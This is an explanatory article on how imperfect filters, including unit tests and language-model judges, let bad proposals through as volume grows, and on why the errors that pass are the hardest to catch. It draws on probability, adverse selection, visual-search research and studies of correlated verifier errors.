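# What slips past an imperfect filter after many proposals

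## What is a leaky filter, and what can go wrong as proposals pile up?

A leaky filter is a check that stops most bad proposals but lets a few through. Suppose an AI system drafts plans for a company, and a manager reads every plan and can veto any of them. She vetoes ninety-seven of every hundred bad plans and approves the other three. At one plan a week this is a small worry, because most of the plans are fine and she catches nearly all of the bad ones. But the same system can draft a thousand plans overnight. Even if she reads the last plan as carefully as the first, she will probably approve a few bad ones.

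The same arrangement appears wherever candidates are easy to produce and something else has to accept or reject them. Programmers run code against unit tests, which are short automatic checks that a program returns the right output for a given input. AI developers have one language model judge the answers of another. Drug companies screen molecules with laboratory assays. In each case, the candidate (a plan, program, answer or molecule) is a *proposal*, and whatever accepts or rejects it is a *filter*. Papers on language models usually call the filter a "verifier".

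### Three rates, and a trap in their names

The *base rate*, b, is the share of proposals that are bad before any filtering. The *miss rate*, p, is the chance that the filter accepts a bad proposal (3% for the manager). The *good-acceptance rate*, g, is the chance that it accepts a good one. The miss rate means little without g, because a manager who vetoes everything has a p of zero but accepts no good proposals.

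Roughly, b is a fact about whoever writes the proposals, and p and g are facts about the filter, though p also depends on which bad proposals arrive. A manager who misses 3% of one drafter's bad plans might miss 20% of another's if the second drafter makes subtler mistakes.

The filter's own record isn't enough to measure p, because it doesn't distinguish bad plans that passed from good ones. Measuring p takes a second, stricter check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used one for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, then ran the solutions that passed the original unit tests on a much larger hidden set of tests. One program that passed the first set but failed the second was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned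 decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they didn't expose the fault. Even the larger set gives only a minimum count of errors, because a wrong program can still pass all of it.

Stroebl and colleagues call such a program a "false positive" because they count acceptance as the positive result. An engineer who builds an alarm to detect bad proposals counts the alarm as the positive result, so the same error (a bad proposal that raises no alarm) is a false negative. The names for wrongly rejecting a good proposal swap in the same way. A reader comparing numbers across papers first has to find out which event each paper counts as positive.

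In the usual statistical sense, with acceptance as the positive result, the false positive rate is the share of *bad* proposals that the filter accepts, which is p. Stroebl and colleagues instead compare models by the probability that a solution is correct given that it passed. One minus that probability is the *bad share among accepted* proposals, which has a different denominator. A weak model can do worse than a strong one on this measure even if the tests miss the same fraction of both models' errors, because more of what the weak model writes is bad.

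The two error rates do different kinds of damage. When a filter rejects many good proposals, it wastes time, and the remedy is to draw more, but drawing more does not remove the errors that enter the output when a filter accepts bad ones. This is why people who sample from language models in bulk value proof checkers, which verify a formal mathematical proof line by line. Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as a filter with a miss rate of zero, and unit tests and language-model judges as leaky.

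### Three different things to worry about

"Something bad will get through" can mean several things, which change differently as proposals pile up. Suppose the manager approves 90% of good plans and 3% of bad ones, and each plan is good or bad independently of the others.

| Plans drafted | Share bad at the start (b) | Chance that she approves at least one bad plan | Bad share among the plans she approves |
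|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 95% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 90% | 94% | 23% |

Going from 100 plans to 1,000 raises the chance of at least one bad approval from about 26% to about 95%, though the approved plans are no worse on average. With b at 10%, the chance of no bad approvals is 0.997 raised to the number of plans. In the last row, a much sloppier drafter produces only 100 plans. The chance of at least one bad approval is almost the same as for the careful drafter's 1,000, but the share of bad plans among those approved is about sixty times as high.

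Which column matters depends on how much harm a bad plan can do. If a single bad plan could ruin the company, the manager should look at the third column and worry about the number of plans. If the plans are small and independent, and the company can tolerate a few failures, she should look at the last column, and the number of plans is not a problem in itself.

Neither column shows *which* bad plans she approves. She might miss 3% of them through lapses of attention that affect all kinds of plan equally. Or she might catch every bad plan except those with a mistake in tax law, which she never studied, and those might make up 3% of the bad plans. Her miss rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, every bad plan she approves has a tax mistake in it. Plans with tax mistakes are then a *blind spot*, a kind of bad proposal that the filter accepts almost every time.

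This shift is called *enrichment*. A trait is enriched when it is more common among accepted proposals than among all proposals. With 1,000 plans and a base rate of 10%, tax mistakes are in 0.30% of the drafts and 0.37% of the approvals, which is only a small rise. But they are in 3% of the bad drafts and 100% of the bad plans she approves. If her misses are random lapses, she can catch nearly all of the remaining bad plans by reading the approved ones a second time, but if her misses are tax mistakes, she can reread them ten times and find none.

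### How people use a filter, and where the proposals come from

A programmer who needs one working function can let a model keep writing programs until one passes the tests. The procedure returns at most one program, so what matters is the share of accepted proposals that are bad. Someone collecting training examples for a model keeps everything that passes, so each further batch of proposals adds bad examples to the collection, without necessarily raising their share. Both practices are called *rejection sampling*. According to Stroebl and colleagues, many leading reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) learned from data that developers had filtered in this way.

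In *best-of-n*, the filter instead scores each of n proposals, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish ranking from accepting and rejecting, but they concede that the boundary can be unclear and that people sometimes call rankers verifiers too. The distinction matters because, without a minimum score, ranking returns a proposal even when all n are bad. Ranking also has its own failure, *extremal Goodhart*, in which a score that tracks quality over the ordinary range stops tracking it at extreme values.

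The source of the proposals can be random or adaptive. A *random generator* draws each proposal independently from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier verdicts. A language model that receives the same prompt a thousand times, with no memory between runs, is effectively a random generator, and its last plan is no better fitted to the manager's weaknesses than its first. With an *adaptive generator*, later proposals depend on earlier verdicts. The same model becomes adaptive if someone pastes the manager's objections into the next prompt or trains it on the plans she approved. Human authors are nearly always adaptive, since few people resubmit a rejected proposal unchanged.

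### What "adverse selection" gets right and wrong

When the bad items that get through a filter are unusually hard to spot, one might say that the filter suffers from adverse selection, a term used in economics. Akerlof (1970) made the idea famous in *The Market for "Lemons"*, though he took the term from insurance textbooks, which used it to explain why Americans over sixty-five had great difficulty buying medical insurance. As the premium rises, the people who still want the policy are increasingly those who expect to need it, so the customers are sicker as a group.

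Akerlof's main example is the used car. The owner has driven the car and knows whether it is a lemon, meaning a defective car. The buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. In his numerical version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at exactly its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

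At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. A buyer values the average car at 0.75, which is below the price. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of cars worth between 0.75 and 1 pull out too. Average quality falls to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer, so the price is again too high. The same thing happens at any price, so nobody trades.

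Economists now often say "private information" instead of "adverse selection". *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for the economics prize that Akerlof shared that year, notes in a footnote that the newer term describes the cause, while "adverse selection" stresses the consequence. Part of the consequence carries over to filters, but the cause does not.

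In both settings, selection depends on something the recipient cannot observe, so the recipient gets a biased sample. A buyer is wrong to expect an average car, as is a manager who assumes that the bad plans she approved resemble the bad ones she vetoed.

But the car's owner has private knowledge and profits from it. A random generator doesn't know which plans are bad and has no motive to slip them through. It would produce the same plans if nobody were checking, so all of the selection comes from the manager's verdicts.

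Overall quality also moves in the opposite direction from Akerlof's market, where good cars leave and the remaining cars are worse than cars in general. Here, good plans stay in the pool, and as long as the manager approves them more readily than bad ones (g greater than p), the approved plans include a smaller share of bad ones than the drafts do. In the first two rows of the table, that share falls from 10% to 0.4%. "Adverse" describes only which bad plans make up the remaining 0.4%.

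An adaptive generator is more like Akerlof's seller. After enough verdicts, its output can reflect the filter's weaknesses, even if it has nothing resembling a motive. Sometimes the proposals come from people who both know those weaknesses and have a motive to exploit them.

### A conference with twice the papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is a current example of proposals multiplying faster than reviewers. It received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. AI tools have since made it much easier to write a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2027 program committee said it could reasonably expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more if it did nothing to curb the growth. It introduced several new rules, including a limit of five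 papers per author, but STOC's public list still showed 1,665 papers in early November 2026. Other conferences have grown even faster. The committee puts submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, at 60,000 for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

The committee also grew, but by much less. STOC's *Call for Papers* for 2026 lists 80 members, and the 2027 committee has 99. That is 10 papers per member in 2026 and about 17 in 2027, though these figures only roughly indicate the workload because members also send papers to outside reviewers. The total of 1,665 papers may also fall, because under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* a paper counts as withdrawn if its authors had not uploaded a video by 16 November.

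Volume is not the committee's only concern. Researchers in the field know that STOC has a high bar and mostly hold their weaker papers back. The committee does not expect the same restraint from authors who are strangers to the field's standards, and it predicts many more mediocre papers. In other words, it expects b to rise along with the number of proposals. (A "bad" proposal here is a paper below the bar, whether or not its proofs are correct.)

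It is harder to say whether p will rise too. Overloaded reviewers presumably miss more, but the committee gives no figures on weak papers that were accepted. Its rules also let reviewers use language models, which could lower p. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that recent models have become much better at checking proofs with the right prompts, which would free the committee to concentrate on quality. STOC is therefore good evidence that proposals can exceed what reviewers can handle, but it doesn't yet show how many weak papers get through.

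Most of Akerlof's story does apply in this case. Authors know whether they understand their own paper, the committee cannot easily tell from the text, and acceptance is worth having. The video rule addresses this gap by requiring an author to explain the work on camera for 20 to 30 minutes. Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 prize, studied such remedies, which are known as signalling. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, they work only if sending the signal is sufficiently less burdensome for some senders than for others. Explaining a proof on camera fits this condition, because it is a modest chore for someone who understands the proof and very hard for someone who does not. Fortnow thinks that an AI-generated video of an author would for now be prohibitively expensive, though he worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt authors who are not native speakers of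 English.

The number of reviewers can sometimes grow too. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence roughly doubled, to nearly 29,000, while its program committee tripled to 28,000. By those figures, the load per reviewer fell. But most members of a committee that triples in a year are new, and they may miss more weak papers than the old committee did, or different kinds.

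## How fast does the risk grow with the number of proposals?

STOC's committee expects more papers and a larger share of weak ones. Basic probability shows that these changes affect a filter's output differently.

### The chance of at least one leak

A proposal leaks when it is bad (probability b) and the filter accepts it anyway (probability p, averaged over bad proposals, since some are harder to catch than others). So each proposal leaks with probability bp and fails to leak with probability 1 − bp. If the generator draws its proposals independently, the chance that none of n proposals leaks is (1 − bp)^n. The chance of at least one bad acceptance is therefore

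1 − (1 − bp)^n

and the expected number of bad acceptances is nbp.

Suppose a manager approves 2% of bad plans, and 5% of the plans she reads are bad. Then bp is 0.001, so she approves an average of one bad plan per 1,000 she reads. Her chance of approving at least one bad plan is about 9.5% over 100 plans, 63% over 1,000 and 95% over 3,000. In about 37% of batches of 1,000, she approves no bad plans, and in some she approves two or three.

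The exact chance of a bad approval never exceeds nbp, and the two are close when nbp is small. At 100 plans, for example, nbp is 10% and the exact chance is 9.5%. This makes nbp a quick way to estimate how good a filter has to be. To keep the chance of any bad approval over 1,000 plans to 1%, nbp has to be about 0.01, so the manager would need a miss rate of about 1 in 5,000 instead of her current 1 in 50.

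A bad proposal is likely to get through much sooner when every proposal is bad (b = 1), as when someone is set on getting a bad plan approved or a language model keeps trying a problem it cannot solve. Against the same manager, a pass becomes more likely than not at 35 tries and 95% likely at 149. If the filter is consistent, these have to be different proposals. A test suite that rejects a program once will normally reject an identical copy every time.

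Near-copies weaken the independence assumption in a similar way. Suppose the drafting system writes plans in families of ten, and the manager approves or vetoes each family as a whole. A thousand plans then give only 100 separate chances of a leak. The expected number of bad approvals is still one, but the chance of having any falls from 63% to 9.5%, and each leak lets ten bad plans through at once.

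### Why the mix stays the same

The bad share among accepted also depends on g. Suppose the manager approves half of the good plans, so g is 0.5. Out of n plans, she approves on average nbp bad ones and n(1 − b)g good ones. The bad share is therefore

nbp / (nbp + n(1 − b)g) = bp / (bp + (1 − b)g)

The n cancels, and the right-hand side is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that an approved plan is bad. From 1,000 plans she approves on average 1 bad plan and 475 good ones, and from 10,000 she approves 10 bad and 4,750 good. In both cases, 0.2% of the approved plans are bad.

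In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same expression for the solutions that developers use to train mathematical models, with a filter that accepts every correct solution (g = 1). They note that the expression does not explicitly depend on the number of samples. In their analysis, the number matters only when they look at how many attempts a particular problem took, because some problems are harder than others.

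But the base rate matters a great deal. If 99% of the plans are bad, the same manager with the same error rates will approve a set of plans that is 80% bad. Her approval multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by p/g, which is 1/25. When 5% of plans are bad, the odds fall from 1:19 to 1:475. When 99% are bad, they fall from 99:1 to about 4:1, which corresponds to the 80% above.

So with a random generator and fixed rates, more proposals lead to more leaks, but the expected share of leaks among accepted proposals stays the same. If STOC's reviewers stayed as careful as before, doubling submissions would not by itself make the accepted papers worse on average, but a rise in the share of weak submissions would.

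### Stopping at the first acceptance

So far the manager keeps every plan that passes. For someone who keeps only one accepted proposal, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula. A generator draws N candidates, and the user picks one at random from those that the filter accepts. If the filter accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. The chance of ending up with a correct candidate is

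S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that a single candidate is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. In terms of the three rates, a = (1 − b)g and s = (1 − b)g + bp. (Iyengar's own p means something else, the chance that a candidate is correct, which is 1 − b. The paper writes f for the miss rate and τ for g.)

The formula is a product of two factors. The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, or one minus the bad share, and it doesn't depend on N. The chance of success therefore rises towards a/s but never exceeds it. Iyengar calls a/s the precision ceiling.

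For the manager with 99% bad plans, the ceiling is about 20%:

| Plans drawn (N) | She approves none | The chosen plan is good | The chosen plan is bad | Chance of a good plan if she never approved a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.8% | 4.5% | 17.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 8.1% | 18.5% | 73.4% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 20.2% | 79.8% | 99.3% |

At 10 plans she does almost as well as a perfect filter, because she usually approves no plan. Iyengar proves that the shortfall is never more than nbp, so it stays small as long as the expected number of leaks does. By 1,000 plans a perfect filter would nearly always deliver a good plan, while she delivers a bad one four times out of five. Drawing more plans has mostly led her to approve a bad plan where she would have approved none, which may well be worse.

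At N = 1 the formula reduces to a, which is lower than 1 − b unless the filter accepts every good candidate, so someone who gets only one attempt and must submit something is better off without the filter. Iyengar found this with a software agent that fixes bugs in real programs. With one attempt per bug, the agent fixed 32.5% of them without a filter and 25.1% when a language model had to approve the fix first, because the filter rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

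Iyengar's proof also shows why it makes sense to stop early. If the candidates arrive in random order, picking at random among the accepted ones is the same as picking the first accepted one. Once a candidate has passed, further draws therefore cannot raise the chance that the final choice is correct. In simulations based on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate while using 5% to 25% less of the budget.

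Stopping at the first approval also limits the risk. If 5% of plans are bad, a manager who stops there has a 0.2% chance of having approved a bad one, and she reads about two plans on average. If she instead reads 1,000 plans and keeps every one she approves, she has a 63% chance of keeping at least one bad plan among roughly 476. But the protection applies to each task separately. If she stops at the first approval on each of 1,000 different tasks, she will approve about two bad plans on average, with an 88% chance of at least one.

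When 99% of plans are bad, keeping every plan she approves can be better than stopping at the first. Out of 1,000 plans she approves about 25, of which 20 are bad and 5 are good. Someone with a stricter second check can still find the 5 good ones. If she had stopped at the first approval, there would be only one plan to check, with an 80% chance of being bad.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows the gap between producing a correct answer and recognising one. In its experiments, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. A single answer was then selected by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers). Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from these methods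 was from 40.50% to 41.41%. They choose among answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, so a/s is not exactly the upper limit on their accuracy. But they face much the same problem, because producing a correct answer helps little if the selection method can't tell it from the wrong ones.

Iyengar fitted the formula to small samples and then forecast the success rate at up to 8,192 samples per problem. With a simulated filter, which satisfies the formula's assumptions by construction, its average error was 1.9 percentage points, against 7.6 for a power law, a simple curve that kept predicting growth. The ceiling is mathematically sound, but forecasting it is harder for a real filter. With real tests on CodeContests programs, the formula's error was 2.1 points and the power law's was 2.8, a much smaller advantage.

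### When the filter is a person

All of this assumes that p stays the same when b changes. That is reasonable for a test suite, which runs the same checks on every program, provided the bad programs contain the same kinds of error. It may not hold for human reviewers, because someone who has just read fifty good plans may expect another and read the next one differently.

Psychologists have studied this with visual search, in which a person decides whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. If each image is a proposal and a target makes it bad, then b is the share of images with a target and p is the share of targets the person misses. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays somewhat like those airport screeners see. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence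 effect.

Two years later Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated the result but disputed what it meant. Their twenty participants looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Ten of them missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools when 50%, 10% and 2% of displays contained one. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10% after corrections. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often notice the rare target but have already pressed "absent" out of habit. They reported no significant effect of rarity once people could correct themselves, but with only ten people in that group, the rise from 4% to 10% may still be a real effect.

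Haste is probably not the whole explanation. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several failed attempts to remove the effect, including making people wait before they could answer. Their own experiments suggest that people's beliefs about how common the targets are contribute to the effect. When they mixed extra displays with known targets into a search task, people found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different cause in the title of their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

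Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists to avoid the problem, because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and do not fall into a rhythm of fast key presses. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a working hospital in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, so half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other 8.

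The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, because the radiologists in the session knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that it should have made the radiologists less careful in the session, which is the opposite of what happened. They also say that a cleaner experiment is impractical, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and reproducing the clinic's rate in a laboratory would mean reading thousands of normal scans.

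*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the best summary of the laboratory work, is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) from how much evidence they demand before they answer "present" (the criterion). When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, since the larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts.

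For a filter, this means p and g rise together. A manager who rarely sees a bad plan becomes more willing to approve any plan, so she misses more bad ones and vetoes fewer good ones. The mammogram study fits this pattern. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Rarity may matter for each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of the game Airport Scanner spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items were different from the common ones, so some of the gap may be due to how hard they were to see. If the rest is due to rarity, a manager could be alert to bad plans in general and still miss a kind she almost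 never sees.

It is less clear how strongly the effect applies to a manager, because much depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Without feedback, the shift can vanish or reverse as people broaden their idea of what counts as a target. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found the usual effect with feedback and a slight shift in the opposite direction without it, though the latter was not statistically significant. A manager seldom learns straight away whether an approval was a mistake, so the effect may be weaker for her than the laboratory figures suggest. But the radiologists presumably had little immediate feedback in the clinic either, and they still missed 30%.

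None of these experiments shows that p rises with n. They vary the share of bad items, so the result about more proposals still holds as long as b stays constant and the reviewer doesn't tire. But a better generator helps less than the fixed-rate formula predicts. If the radiologists' rates from the session (12% of cancers missed, 73% of normal scans passed) had held in the clinic, then at a cancer rate of 1% they would have missed 1.2 cancers in every 1,000 scans, and 0.17% of the scans they passed would have contained cancer. With the clinic's rates, these figures are 3 cancers and 0.38%. The 0.38% is still far below the 14% in the session, but it is more than twice what the formula predicts.

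Testing a reviewer on a stack of cases, half of them bad, and counting her misses probably gives too low a value of p for work in which bad cases are rare. Suppose the manager's 2% came from such a test, and her real miss rate is higher in the same proportion as the radiologists' was, which makes it 5%. Her chance of approving at least one bad plan in 1,000 would then be 92% instead of 63%.

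## Why are accepted bad proposals the hardest ones to catch?

The miss rate p in the formulas so far is an average over all bad proposals, but the rate can be much higher for some kinds of mistakes than for others. In a less extreme version of the example of the manager who never studied tax law, one in a hundred of the bad plans she reads has a tax mistake, and she approves 90% of those. She approves only 0.1% of the other bad plans. Her average miss rate is about 1%, but nine in ten of the bad plans she approves have a tax mistake. If she reads her approved plans again, she will miss 81% of the bad ones, compared with about 1% on the first reading.

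### How a filter reweights the bad proposals

Let D(x) be the share of bad proposals that are of kind x, and let p(x) be the chance that the filter accepts a bad proposal of that kind. A randomly chosen bad proposal is of kind x and passes with probability D(x)p(x). Adding this up over all kinds gives the average miss rate, E[p], which is the p of the earlier formulas. Among the bad proposals that pass, the share of kind x is therefore

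D(x)p(x) / E[p]

So the filter multiplies each kind of mistake's share of the bad plans by p(x)/E[p]. This factor is about 90 for tax mistakes and 0.1 for all others, so tax mistakes go from 1% of all bad plans to 90% of the bad plans she approves.

Statisticians use the same arithmetic on purpose in rejection sampling, in the original sense of the term. When they can't draw directly from the distribution they want, they draw from an easier one and accept each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow the distribution they want. A leaky filter also turns one distribution into another, but without anyone choosing the resulting distribution.

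The number of proposals doesn't appear in the formula, so with a random generator, the first bad plan she approves is as likely to have a tax mistake as the thousandth. None of this requires the generator to have any intent.

To find how hard the accepted bad proposals are to catch, weight each p(x) by its new share:

Σ p(x) · D(x)p(x)/E[p] = E[p²]/E[p] = E[p] + Var(p)/E[p]

The last step uses the definition of variance, Var(p) = E[p²] − E[p]². Since a variance is never negative, accepted bad proposals are on average at least as hard to catch as bad proposals in general, and they are harder whenever p(x) varies at all. Here is the manager's case, starting from 100,000 bad plans:

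| | With a tax mistake | With another mistake | Total | Share missed at this look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans drafted | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | |
| Approved once | 900 | 99 | 999 | 1.0% |
| Approved twice | 810 | 0.1 | 810 | 81% |
| Approved three times | 729 | about 0 | 729 | 90% |

"Hardest to catch" means hardest for this filter. A tax adviser might spot all 900 at a glance. The claim is also about averages. If only one bad plan in 10,000 had a tax mistake, just 8% of the bad plans she approved would have one, because that share depends on how common the mistake is as well as how often she misses it. Even so, she would miss 0.11% of the bad plans on the first look and 7.5% of the ones she had approved on a second look.

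At one extreme, a test suite always gives the same verdict on the same program. Every p(x) is then 0 or 1, so p² equals p and the ratio is 1. Running the tests again catches none of the errors that got through, just as a molecule that interferes with a laboratory assay tends to pass again when someone repeats the assay. At the other extreme, p(x) is the same for every bad proposal, so the variance is zero and a second check catches the remaining bad proposals at the same rate as the first.

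### More looks by the same filter

The table assumes that each look at a proposal gives an independent verdict with the same p(x). The share of bad proposals that survive k looks is then E[p^k], and the next look misses a fraction E[p^(k+1)]/E[p^k] of the survivors. Han (2026) proves in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that if p(x) varies across bad proposals, this fraction rises with every look and approaches the highest p(x) among them.

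The manager's highest p(x) is 0.9, so each further look removes only about a tenth of the remaining bad plans. If her errors were independent between looks, two looks would cut her miss rate from 1% to 0.01%. With her blind spot, reaching 0.01% takes 44 looks. If she approved *every* plan with a tax mistake, no number of looks would bring her miss rate below 1%.

The gap can be large even without such a stark blind spot. In one of Han's examples, half of all answers are wrong to begin with, and the verifier accepts every right answer and on average 30% of wrong ones. Its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about twenty times as many. Han has so far tested the theory only on simulated data.

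The same simulations show how hard it is to tell whether a blind spot is total. Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation fairly well. But with five verdicts each, a verifier that always accepts a tenth of the wrong answers looks almost the same as one that accepts that tenth 97% of the time. Han needed 50 verdicts to distinguish them. The difference matters because repeated checks would eventually remove those errors with the second verifier but never with the first.

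Extra looks also remove good proposals, which can raise the share of bad ones among those approved. Suppose 5% of plans are bad, and at each look the manager approves a random half of the remaining good plans. After one look, 0.11% of the approved plans are bad. After two looks it is 0.17%, and after ten it is 16%. The number of bad plans falls with every look, but after the first, the number of good plans falls faster. Another look lowers the share of bad plans only if the surviving good plans pass more often than the surviving bad ones, and in this example the bad plans that survive the first look pass the second 81% of the time, compared with 50% for the good ones. A real manager would probably be more consistent about which good plans she approves, so this example is more extreme than most. In a milder one from Han, the share of right answers peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to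 62% after twenty.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The idea behind this calculation is older than language models. In the 1980s, engineers who needed extremely reliable software, such as flight control software, considered having several teams write the same program independently and letting the programs vote on each output. The approach came from hardware, where engineers treat the failures of duplicate parts as independent and multiply their probabilities.

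Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this multiplication fails for programs even if the teams never speak to each other. Suppose that a proportion θ of the programmers who could have written the program would get a particular input wrong. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ², so over all inputs they fail together with probability E[θ²]. Independence would give E[θ]², which is smaller by the variance of θ. The programs therefore fail independently only if programmers are equally likely to get every input wrong, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

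They compared this to tossing two coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of tails, and under the other 60%. Overall, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other. Seeing one tail makes the 60% condition more likely, and therefore another tail more likely. In the same way, a plan that has fooled the manager once is probably one of those that tend to fool her.

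To see how much this could matter, Eckhardt and Lee used a made-up distribution, acknowledging that they had no data on real programs. In it, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and at most 10% of programmers write a program that fails on any given input. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Under this distribution, it takes seventeen.

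*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the theory to checks instead of programs, with faults in place of inputs. It includes data from computer science students who looked for faults that researchers had planted in two simulated railway-signalling programs, eight faults in each. The 27 students who checked the code by reading it missed 43% of the faults on average, but the share of students who missed a given fault ranged from 0% to 81%. From these figures, two students reading the same code separately would both miss 24% of the faults, compared with 18% if their misses were independent. The second student would therefore miss 57% of the faults that the first had missed.

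That is a much smaller difference than the manager's 81% against 1%, mainly because the students missed so many faults of every kind. The better a filter is on average, the further a second look can fall short of the first.

### Two filters with different blind spots

So far the second look has come from the same filter, or from one with the same weaknesses. For two different filters with miss rates p₁(x) and p₂(x), the chance that both accept a bad proposal is

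E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁]E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂)

provided that the two verdicts on any given proposal are independent. If the covariance is zero, two filters that each miss 2% together miss 0.04%. If both miss exactly the same proposals, they still miss 2%. The covariance can even be negative, when one filter is strong where the other is weak, which is why the choice of a second filter can matter more than its average accuracy.

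Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the same quantity in terms of the correlation ρ between the two filters' errors. For two filters with the same miss rate m, both accept a bad proposal with probability

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Dividing the joint miss rate by m gives the share of one filter's misses that the other also misses, m + ρ(1 − m). When m is small, this is roughly ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, the second filter lets through at least a quarter of what the first one missed. For two filters that each miss 2%, the joint miss rate is 0.53%, about thirteen times the rate if their misses were independent.

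Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of about this size. They asked 15 open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, to judge the same true and false claims, and compared the models in pairs. The errors in the models' written verdicts had an average correlation of 0.25, and both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activations instead, both models accepted only 9.1%. The share fell because these verdicts were more accurate, even though their errors were slightly more correlated, at 0.28.

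Using models from different developers did little to reduce joint acceptance of false claims. With one method of reading the activations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose slightly. One reason is that these judges were wrong so often that many of their shared errors would have happened even with no correlation. If two filters each missed only 2%, the same drop in correlation would remove about a quarter of their shared misses.

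### How much do panels of model judges overlap?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading model judges together carry about two effective votes. The models, from seven developers, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites this result in its survey of 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks used to train language models.

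The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would stay below 2.6. The nine judges' majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if the judges had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The most worrying result for a filter is that the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items on which all nine gave the same answer, while independence predicts about 0.02%.

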